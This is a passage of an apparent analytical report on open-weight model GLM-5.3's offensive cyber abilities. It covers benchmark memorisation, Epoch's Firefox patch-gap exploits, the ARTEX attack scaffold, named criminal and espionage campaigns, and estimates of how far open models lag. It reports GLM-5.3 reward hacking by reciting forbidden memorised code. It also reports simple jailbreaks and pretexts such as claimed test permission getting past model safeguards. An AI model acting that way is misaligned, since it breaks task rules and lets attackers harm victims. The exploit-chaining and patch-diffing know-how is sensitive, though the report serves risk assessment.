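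A model can complete a scenario once and fail it many times, so the result doesn't show how reliable GLM-5.3 is. The result is also well below those of the best closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, though AsiaOne cautions that the tests were not identical.

Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Open models may therefore have begun completing long attacks more than four months after closed ones, as GLM-5.2's results on AISI's simulated network also suggested.

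### Code the model remembered

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws deliberately added to open-source programs. Models are trained on a lot of open-source code, so a model may remember the original program. It could then find the flaw by comparing the two versions, without understanding why the changed code is vulnerable.

That seems to have happened often. Irregular's researchers used an AI agent to help review records of successful runs and found that remembered code had contributed to about 80% of them. Sometimes it gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The share of successes that depended on memory must therefore be lower than 80%, but measuring it would require running the same test on code the model had never seen.

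In separate tests, Irregular prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular considers this reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward while breaking the rules of the task. Rewarding such answers in training could teach models to ignore instructions.

This weakens the 84.5% on CyberGym more than most other results. All 1,507 flaws in the benchmark are public and come from open-source projects, so GLM-5.3 may have memorized the repaired code or an input that triggers the flaw. Z.ai removed the projects' version histories and blocked most websites, which prevents the model from looking up answers but not from recalling them. A high score is still evidence that the model can reproduce known flaws, but weaker evidence that it can find new ones.

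ExploitBench is less vulnerable to this problem because it gives every model a description of the flaw and the patch that repairs it, so remembering the original code would add little. But researchers have published analyses and exploits for some known browser flaws, and the Japanese institute warns that GLM-5.3 may have learned from them. GLM-5.3's exploits do work, since the grading program runs each submission and checks its effects, but it is uncertain whether the model could write one for a flaw that nobody has discussed publicly.

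For some attacks, a remembered exploit is as useful as a new one. Many computers run software with known flaws that their owners have not fixed, and a criminal who wants to attack them needs only an exploit that works.

Memorisation is also unlikely to explain most of the gain over GLM-5.2. Both models share a base and whatever it memorised in pre-training, so comparing them largely removes that source of contamination. It doesn't remove the effect of material that Z.ai added in post-training. If the new data on vulnerabilities included flaws from CyberGym or ExploitBench, or if practice made the model better at using what it remembered, some of the improvement would not carry over to unfamiliar software.

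Irregular's three completed attacks are harder to explain by memory. The model had to move between machines in simulated networks and recover from failures, and remembering an open-source program would help with only a small part of this. The model also could not have recalled the location of a flaw that nobody had found before, so any of Z.ai's 2,436 findings that were truly new are good evidence of skill. Even so, the model might have recognised a mistake it had seen in another program.

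According to Irregular, closed models also use remembered code, so its use is not a reason to discount only GLM-5.3's scores. Remembered code could still distort comparisons if some models remember more of a particular test than others. The 80% figure comes from successful GLM-5.3 runs and can't be used to correct the gap with closed models.

### Safeguards and the case for release

Z.ai said it screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Of these protections, only the refusal training comes with the downloaded model.

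That training offered little protection in outside tests. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to Mythos Preview for fear of misuse. Evidence that a similar model is dangerous without such restrictions supports that decision and could discourage customers from choosing a cheaper rival. But Anthropic gains little commercially by reporting that a free model nearly equals one it had treated as exceptional. CAISI and the Japanese institute independently found that GLM-5.3 was very capable. The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution, because Anthropic was testing its own products against a competitor's.

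Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. This is a reasonable point. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may never get into such a programme. GLM-5.3 lets that volunteer search for flaws without asking anyone's permission. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that its skills can help defenders.

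After a defender finds a flaw, someone still has to fix it and users have to install the fix, while an attacker can use a working exploit immediately. GLM-5.3 improved most over GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, which defenders need less often than help with finding and fixing flaws. Z.ai could have offered the defensive benefits through OpenVuln alone, but then small teams would have had to send Z.ai their code and depend on its permission, much as they would with a closed American model.

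## GLM-5.3 against Firefox and Chrome

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could get through the defences of complete, up-to-date browsers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, report that the model built working attacks on six successive versions of Firefox, but that similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. People were using these browsers that autumn, so the experiment is closer to a real attack than any benchmark test of an open-weight model.

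### The patch gap

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so the fix for a security flaw appears in the source code before it reaches users. This delay is called the patch gap. During that time, an attacker can read the fix and work out the flaw, which is still present in the version almost everyone is running.

Mozilla makes security fixes harder to spot by describing them as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It also restricts access to the bug reports until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). An attacker therefore has to find the security fixes in the published code, then write an exploit before the update goes out.

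People have known about this weakness for decades, but few had the skill and speed to use it. Closed models began to change that. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built code-execution exploits from 8 of them on its own. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*, Anthropic concluded that one person could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but anyone can download GLM-5.3.

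### One instruction and 48 hours

Epoch set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each attempt, it gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and information that was public by that version's release date. Epoch first instructed the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release. The model then had up to 48 hours to choose the flaws and build the attack without help.

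The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. A real attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or login cookies and get into some of the visitor's accounts. Reading files this way is less than full control of the computer, but more than running code inside the browser's JavaScript engine, which was the top tier of ExploitBench. Firefox confines a web page's code to a sandbox, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an attacker needs to combine several flaws to compromise the whole browser.

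GLM-5.3 succeeded against every Firefox version current between 17 September and 26 October (156.0, 156.0.1, 157.0, 157.0.1, 158.0 and 158.0.1). The fastest success took about 12 hours. Attacking each version cost about $1,000 at the prices companies charge for running the model.

In one attempt, the model gained some control over the browser's memory but still couldn't reach the file. It diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added more stages until the page worked. The open models of 2025 were often bad at this kind of recovery.

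Memorised answers are also a much smaller concern here than on CyberGym. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights by the end of August, so the model's training data can't include fixes that Mozilla's programmers wrote in September and October. The training data probably did include plenty of older Firefox code, and familiarity with that code would have helped the model navigate the codebase, as it would help any experienced attacker.

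Success on all six versions is weaker evidence than six independent successes would be, because neighbouring versions share most of their code. An approach that works on 157.0 has a good chance of working on 157.0.1. The result also counts versions rather than attempts, so it doesn't show how likely a single run is to succeed.

### No provider stepped in

None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 for Epoch, including Z.ai, blocked the work, and the model didn't refuse it. Ament and colleagues described the task as a security exercise, but they write that their actions otherwise looked the same as a real attacker's.

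An attacker might therefore not need private hardware, despite the screening and monitoring that Z.ai had announced. For occasional use, paying by the token is much cheaper than renting a server large enough to hold the weights.

### The flaw that nobody had published

Every successful attack on the most recent Firefox versions relied on both a published fix and a separate flaw that Mozilla had not yet repaired and nobody had made public. The model used the published fix to gain limited control over the browser, then used the unpublished flaw to reach the visitor's files. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 rediscovered the second flaw on its own in every attempt.

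This makes the model look more capable, since finding an unknown flaw is harder than working backwards from a fix. But it also makes the experiment a less pure test of the patch gap, because GLM-5.3 succeeded on those versions with a published fix while one particular flaw was still open. If that flaw had been closed, the model would have needed another, and the experiment didn't measure how often it would have found one within 48 hours.

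If a model finds a flaw every time it is run, other people running it will probably find the flaw too, so keeping it secret offers little protection. Defenders can look for such flaws first by running the model on their own code. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with stronger closed models since February and still hadn't fixed this flaw when Epoch reported it, which suggests that one set of models can miss flaws that another will find.

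### What the $1,000 covers

Epoch spent more than $100,000 on computing for the Firefox work, including preliminary testing and building a realistic offline environment. Six attacks at $1,000 each cost about $6,000, so at least $94,000 went on everything else.

The two figures answer different questions. The $1,000 is the cost of attacking one more version for a team that already has a working set-up. The rest is setup cost, which the team pays once. If setup costs *S* and each attack costs *c*, the average cost of *n* attacks is

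*S*/*n* + *c*

The table shows how much this average depends on the number of attacks. The middle row assumes a newcomer could get the set-up working for $10,000, an invented figure.

| Setup cost | Average for 1 version | For 6 versions | For 50 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $94,000 | $95,000 | $16,700 | $2,900 |
| $10,000 | $11,000 | $2,700 | $1,200 |
| None | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A newcomer would probably spend less on setup than Epoch did. Epoch had to recreate what was public on past dates and keep the model away from real systems, whereas a criminal can use the live internet. Epoch must also have spent some money on ideas that didn't work. Anyone starting now knows that the attack is possible, which model can do it and roughly how little instruction it needs.

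However, Epoch's $100,000 covers only computing, not the time of the six authors that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for the full report. They could also tell a real success from a false one and repair the test environment when it broke, which a beginner might struggle to do. A criminal would then have to lure people to the page, hide the server behind it and make money from the stolen data.

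Breaking into Firefox would therefore probably cost a newcomer more than $1,000 but less than $100,000, though Epoch didn't measure this. Someone could do so by giving a person with ordinary computer skills the published report and a budget, then recording how much they spend before their first working attack on a test machine.

Setup costs also protect less than they seem to, because software is easy to copy. Once one group has built a working setup, the group can sell or leak it, and later users pay little more than the cost per attack. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework built to turn patches into exploits in November, so somebody has already paid for a setup of this general kind.

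The six Firefox versions covered 40 days, or about one every 6.7 days. At that pace, attacking every new version would cost around $55,000 a year after setup. A government could easily afford this, and a successful criminal group could manage it, but most amateurs could not. An exploit finished 12 to 48 hours after a release would have roughly five or six days of use before the next version, and longer against people who update late.

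All of this assumes the cost per attack stays at $1,000. The cost may have risen since Mozilla closed the extra flaw, and it may fall again as open models improve.

### The failure against Chrome

Epoch also spent around $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome without getting a comparable result. That would pay for about 100 runs at the Firefox price. If 100 independent runs had all failed, a success rate above 3% per run would be unlikely. The actual upper limit is higher, because some of the money presumably went on preparation and the runs may not have been independent.

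The failure against Chrome shows that the Firefox result doesn't necessarily carry over to other browsers. Ament and colleagues don't treat it as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public.

GLM-5.3 had already run code in Chrome's JavaScript engine on ExploitBench, so it may only have lacked a way through Chrome's remaining defences. If so, the difference between the two browsers could be as small as one unpublished flaw that Firefox happened to have that autumn. Alternatively, Chrome may be much harder to attack. Epoch's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

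### Mozilla's response

Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, two days before Epoch published its full report. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks considerably harder, but it is not yet known whether they would work against 159.0.

Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them rated high, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). The total is partly the result of Mozilla now listing each memory flaw found by its own staff separately, instead of grouping them into one entry as it used to.

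Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has released over seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025, thanks to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mozilla has also seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some of the flaws those stronger models found.

Fixing a flaw found with the best closed models removes it permanently, but the published fix also gives attackers a hint for the few days before release. Finding seven times as many flaws means publishing far more hints, and those days become more dangerous as open models get better at working out flaws from fixes. The search is probably still worthwhile, because attackers could eventually find many of the same flaws unaided. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

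Mozilla has halved Firefox's release cycle and moved to weekly updates. It has also gone back to withholding regression tests until a fix ships. These tests check that an old flaw hasn't returned, so reading one can reveal how the flaw works.

Mozilla's new idea is to stagger fixes by layer of defence, so that fixes for the page's own process and fixes for the sandbox are not exposed at the same time. Published code would then give an attacker only one of the two parts needed. The engineer Bobby Holley says this would require coordinating several development processes, and Mozilla has set no date for it.

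Staggering would help against an attacker who relies entirely on published fixes. It would not by itself have stopped Epoch's attacks on the most recent versions, because GLM-5.3 found the second part without a published fix. The plan depends on Mozilla finding such flaws before attackers do, and Mozilla had not found this one.

### Shortening the gap

Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, move them from test versions to the stable release faster, and avoid publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Chrome has moved to weekly updates, but the researchers doubt that a week is short enough when GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. But Mozilla still wants several days of testing before each release, since a hurried fix can break the browser for its users.

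Secrecy before release also has limits. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned. Even a vague warning to users might therefore reveal nearly as much as the fix.

Secrecy also doesn't help after a patch is released, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one. They may not need the source code. Microsoft doesn't publish the code for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, but Mythos Preview turned 8 of 21 kernel patches into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

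Browsers are a relatively good case for defenders because they update themselves often. According to KIberblick, Epoch is more worried about phones and home routers, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, a one-week delay leaves five days to use it, while a two-month delay leaves about 58.

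## Attackers' use of open-weight models

By autumn 2026, criminals and spies were using open-weight models, most often DeepSeek's, in real break-ins. They mainly exploited familiar weaknesses, quickly and cheaply. There is little public evidence that these attacks involved the advanced exploit writing that recent benchmarks measure. No public case clearly shows an attacker running a model on private hardware, but investigators would be unlikely to notice if one did.

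### The autumn warnings

Most of the warnings concern ARTEX, a free penetration-testing scaffold that a Chinese developer released in the summer of 2026. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents work out and run the commands. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert from 13 November, explains that ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The user connects it to an outside provider's model, which can be closed, such as Claude, or open-weight, such as DeepSeek or GLM. The term "open-source" in news reports about ARTEX therefore refers to the scaffold, not the model used in a particular attack.

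The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on 24 November. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and identified ARTEX as the main tool, along with five similar ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold.

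The NCSC said that attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to AI models. In this official statement, the NCSC treats open models as contributing to the problem, but gives resold access as an alternative. Martin's account contains no figures for how many attackers used each or how many incidents there were.

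The FBI's November alert reports that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX consoles that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their balance of capability and low cost, and to a lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its Flash models, so this finding concerns open-weight models. However, the alert elsewhere groups "open-source or Chinese-origin" models together and includes Grok, which is American. That category mixes a model's nationality with whether its weights are public, so it can't be used to count open-weight use.

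On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to AI attack software in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. US agencies now use "super intelligence" as a label for AI, as Constantin (2026) explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The notice names no victims, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) adds that it gives no incident count. Because the notice attributes the attacks to AI in general, the November alert remains the better evidence on open models.

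The evidence from Japan has a weaker link to open models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators linked ARTEX to attacks on financial institutions in Japan and South Korea. The article doesn't name the model used in the Japanese attacks, so that model could have been open or closed.

### Incidents with named models

In three sets of attacks, investigators could name an open-weight model. All three findings come from CrowdStrike, an American security company.

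| Attacks | Period in 2026 | Models | How CrowdStrike knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four criminal or unidentified groups | May to August | Mostly Claude, also DeepSeek | The groups left their servers open |
| South Korean financial firms | Late September to early October | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Configuration files and session histories in open directories |
| Vapor Panda, a group linked to China | October | Mainly DeepSeek, and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not confirm | Agent transcripts on an exposed server |

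The South Korean case is the best documented. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traces the attacks to infrastructure the company had identified. Coker's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that one IP address hosted both the attacker's copy of ARTEX and an open directory, which led investigators to a second server with more files. The attacker got into one bank's loan inquiry service for brokers and another's mobile system for staff. Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people, respectively.

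The evidence for these breaches therefore goes beyond a security company's claim, but much about them remains uncertain. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. The attacker's identity, the full extent of the break-ins and the amount of stolen data were unconfirmed.

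CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage campaign against more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) summarises the findings. The attackers used one server to launch attacks in at least 14 countries over 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that they remained active inside nine organisations after breaking in, and found attempts to guess or test passwords at 12 more. It also reported extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries. No government or victim had confirmed these findings by early November.

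In one of these intrusions, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the average costs AISI calculated for its network tests in July, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because CrowdStrike did not specify which DeepSeek model the group used, and prices have changed since. A government could afford either sum, but the difference would matter to a criminal attacking hundreds of companies.

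The four groups from the summer mostly used versions of Claude, a closed model, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming they had permission to test the target's security. One group compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine health care. Two others had less technical skill but still broke into several targets.

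Another case suggests more advanced ability. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure attributed a September attack on its own network to an autonomous AI agent working with ARTEX. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute said that the agent used two previously unknown flaws and went from first access to full control in 12 minutes. This is closer to what Epoch demonstrated than to an ordinary password attack. But Bot Mutiny's account does not identify the model, so the case can't count as evidence about open-weight models.

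### Why private use is hard to observe

Identifying the model used in an attack usually requires records from the attacker's side. The targeted company may recognise the ARTEX scaffold from names in the traffic, or suspect an AI agent because the attacker revises failed attempts within seconds. But an attacker can disguise the scaffold's name, and two different models can send the same commands.

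Developers of closed models have records of their customers' requests. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes several operations that Anthropic disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. A company that hosts an open-weight model could keep similar records. If attackers run the weights themselves, no outside company receives their requests, and investigators have to wait for the attackers to make a mistake or get access to their computers.

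*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026), from Cisco's security researchers, analyses prompt logs from attackers' own machines. The logs came from applications such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so they show how attackers used cloud-based AI but not how many had stopped using it.

Known cases can therefore badly misrepresent which models attackers use. Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and 100 run open models privately. If 5% of each group leave their files exposed, and the closed providers independently catch 20% of their attackers, investigators will learn of 24 attackers who use closed models but only 5 who run open ones. Closed models will seem almost five times as popular, although equally many attackers use each kind. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real bias, which also means that the known private users are likely to be unusually careless.

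Even good records can mislead investigators about which model an attacker used. Press accounts of the South Korean case say the attacker asked "Claude" where to sell stolen data. But they also say the attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok through Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, which can work with other companies' models. Unless the session histories identify the model that answered, the question may have gone to GLM-5.3 or Grok.

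It is similarly unclear whether the attackers who used DeepSeek ran the model themselves. The FBI says that ARTEX connects to outside providers, so many of the attackers probably paid DeepSeek or another hosting company to run it. If so, these attacks show that an open-weight model is useful to attackers, but not that they needed its weights. The host could have monitored the requests and banned the customer. Publishing the weights still makes bans less effective, because a customer banned by one host can go to another.

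Investigators may already have evidence of whether attackers run open-weight models through commercial hosts or on private servers. A scaffold's configuration normally includes the address it sends requests to, which would often distinguish the two. The FBI and CrowdStrike could publish how many attackers used each without naming any victims.

Reports that attribute attacks can also be wrong about the damage. One version of the FBI's November alert says that a break-in affecting customers of ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempts to sign in to those accounts. The weaker claim is safer to rely on until someone explains the change.

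### What an attacker needs besides the weights

Someone with a copy of GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro still needs a powerful server to run it. The security researcher Joshua Saxe estimates in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 can run privately on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. Renting them creates payment and customer records. Compressed versions would need less memory but might be less capable.

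Most attackers don't need their own server, because they can pay a host by the token or steal somebody else's access. Greig reports that Amazon found groups stealing credentials for AI models on a large scale. The groups searched for more keys using computing billed to the stolen ones. The advertised price of a model hardly matters to these attackers, and a closed model may cost them no more than an open one until its provider cancels the key.

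A good scaffold was harder to get before ARTEX. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, according to Axios. But Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits then in circulation weren't very good, and that attackers lacked the skill to use AI on the scale they wanted. With ARTEX, attackers no longer have to develop some of that skill themselves.

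The ARTEX scaffold is also nearly impossible to withdraw. Its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had kept copies and a commercial version exists. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX consoles visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count measures the scaffold's spread, not the number of attackers.

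Each model started with a foothold in AISI's simulated network, but a real attacker has to get in first. Attackers have often done so without an advanced exploit. The FBI lists leaked passwords, weak administrator credentials and neglected systems such as supplier portals among the ways in. Criminals can also buy a foothold from access brokers, who break into networks and sell the access.

In one Vapor Panda attack, a human operator provided crucial help by giving the agent a 2022 file from a Greek government entity's mail server. The file contained authentication keys that had probably not changed since then, and the agent used them to forge administrator access and read mailboxes. Transcripts from the campaign also contain human instructions at important decision points.

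Defenders may still stop the attack after that. The FBI describes a case in which security software on a company's computers blocked an attempt to reach the domain controllers, the machines that manage accounts across the network. AISI's network lacked this kind of active defence. AI agents also tend to generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect, though the NCSC warns that future scaffolds may be stealthier.

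Finally, a criminal needs a way to profit. Stolen data is worth little without a buyer, which is presumably why the South Korean attacker asked about Telegram groups that trade in it. Ransomware gangs need a way to receive and move payments. A state espionage group doesn't have this problem because it wants the information itself, so cheaper hacking may help spies more directly than it helps criminals.

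CrowdStrike expects these obstacles to matter less for beginners. In October, it warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous over the following 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). The two less skilled groups from the summer are some evidence for this forecast.

### Would an openly released Mythos have been tolerable?

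Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold of ability, its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected an open Mythos to cause more incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump in risk.

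Lambert partly revised this view on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). By then, developers had disclosed so many critical flaws that people spoke of a "Black October". Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor description of the expensive changes the software industry would have to make, and that some people in AI safety had described the coming instability reasonably. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

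The scale of the known damage fits Lambert's view better than it fits the most alarming predictions. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. The autumn attacks exposed the data of tens of thousands of people and reached government ministries, but there is no public evidence that open models crippled essential services. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials linked none of the outages that hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic and several banks in mid-November to ARTEX.

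In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from its annual review, the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating routine tasks to AI. AI may not have caused all of that increase, since expanding groups have other reasons to adopt new tools.

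But Lambert's evidence was weaker than it looked in early October, because the rise that the NCSC reported in November had begun in September. Some of what he was looking for had already happened but was not yet public. Attackers also need time to adopt a new model. In the reported cases, they mostly used DeepSeek, and GLM-5.3 appears only in South Korea, as a supplement. A quiet first month was weak evidence of what would happen once many attackers used a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

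Comparing April with autumn is also difficult because defenders had almost five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In that time they used closed models to find and fix thousands of flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of that work was done. The available evidence doesn't show whether the autumn's limited damage means that Lambert was right about the danger or that the delay helped.

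In April, Anthropic warned that such skills would spread and that the consequences could be "severe" for economies, public safety and national security. Its September tests found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, which supports the first prediction. The prediction of severe harm remains unproven, but a few months without a catastrophe can't refute it, because Anthropic gave no date or level of damage by which to judge it.

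Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in 2025 that even small open models might eventually reach the company's "High" level of cyber risk. The rise in attacks reported by the NCSC suggests that AI already increases harm through existing routes. It does not show that small open models have reached the "High" level, because the reported attacks involved large models, human operators and good scaffolds.

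Saxe argued in June that open-weight models are dangerous more because they give attackers privacy than because of their raw ability. Providers of closed models log everything users type, and he said fear of exposure had discouraged attackers from using them. He thought GLM-5.2 removed that fear and predicted a criminal market in hosted open models. Attackers used mostly Claude in the summer cases and mostly DeepSeek in October, which fits his argument. However, price and weak safeguards could also explain the change, and three sets of attacks are too few to establish a trend.

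Other evidence suggests that fear of monitoring is not the main obstacle. The four summer groups used Claude even though their sessions were logged. The South Korean attacker asked for help with a résumé in a Claude Code session and gave personal details, including an age and a university. Careful attackers may have moved to private models unnoticed, as Saxe feared, but those who were detected seem to have worried little about monitoring.

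Saxe nevertheless opposes focusing on keeping the best closed models away from attackers. He wants defenders and their suppliers to get those models quickly, even if some attackers get them too. Lambert similarly sees open models as providing balance. The amount of repair work supports their views. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the head of the NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

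Critical flaws can also be hard to exploit. CrowdStrike judged that practical obstacles would probably limit immediate widespread exploitation of PHP2Shell, one of the best-known flaws of Black October. Counting disclosures therefore overstates the harm so far, and part of the increase in disclosures reflects defenders finding flaws before attackers do.

Defenders may take longer to benefit from AI than attackers. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes someone else's server, but a defender who gives an agent the same freedom may shut down their own company. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

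Much of the defenders' progress also doesn't address the weaknesses that the autumn attackers exploited. AI is helping developers fix flaws in software, but the NCSC says that attackers were using known weaknesses, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Finding more bugs in Linux would not have protected the Greek mailboxes, because protecting them required replacing the old keys.

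## How far open models lag, and how the lag is calculated

Published estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two to ten months. Part of that range reflects real differences between models and between kinds of skill. The rest comes from each evaluator's choice of test, closed model for comparison, and the two dates used to calculate the lag.

Most of the estimates come from AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI. CAISI (2026) matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model four months older on cyber and to one six months older overall. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3. Another cyber estimate comes from a study that Clark's newsletter summarised and 4o4-ai reposted. The study rates a model by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For general ability, *How Far Behind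 Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Open model | Lag in months | Source and date | Method | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of January–September 2025 | 6–10 | AISI, July 2026 | Comparable closed model, internal tests | Cyber |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 5.7 | Study reposted by 4o4-ai, 2026 | Length of tasks solved | Cyber |
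| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 | AISI, July 2026 | Comparable closed model | Cyber: narrow tasks and networks |
| GLM-5.2 | about 4 | CAISI, July 2026 | Item response scale | Cyber |
| GLM-5.3 | about 4 | CAISI, September 2026 | Government assessment | Cyber |
| GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | Cyber |
| Leading models up to October 2025 | 3 on average | Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | General |
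| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 | CAISI, May 2026 | Item response scale and trend lines | Five domains |
| Leading models since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | General |
| GLM-5.2 | about 6 | CAISI, July 2026 | Item response scale | Five domains |
| Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 | Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to pass a chosen closed model | Agent tasks |
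| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 at release, 3.1 a month later | Raschka, December 2026 | First public closed model with that score | General |

An open model's lag in general ability is a poor guide to its lag in hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier on cyber than overall. Epoch AI's figures instead show a larger lag on cyber, with open models four months behind in general and GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber, although the general figure is an average over several months and the cyber figure is for a single point in October.

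The evidence for the improvement from 2025 to 2026 is also weak. AISI's figure of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check whether AISI chose the matching closed models in the same way in both years.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

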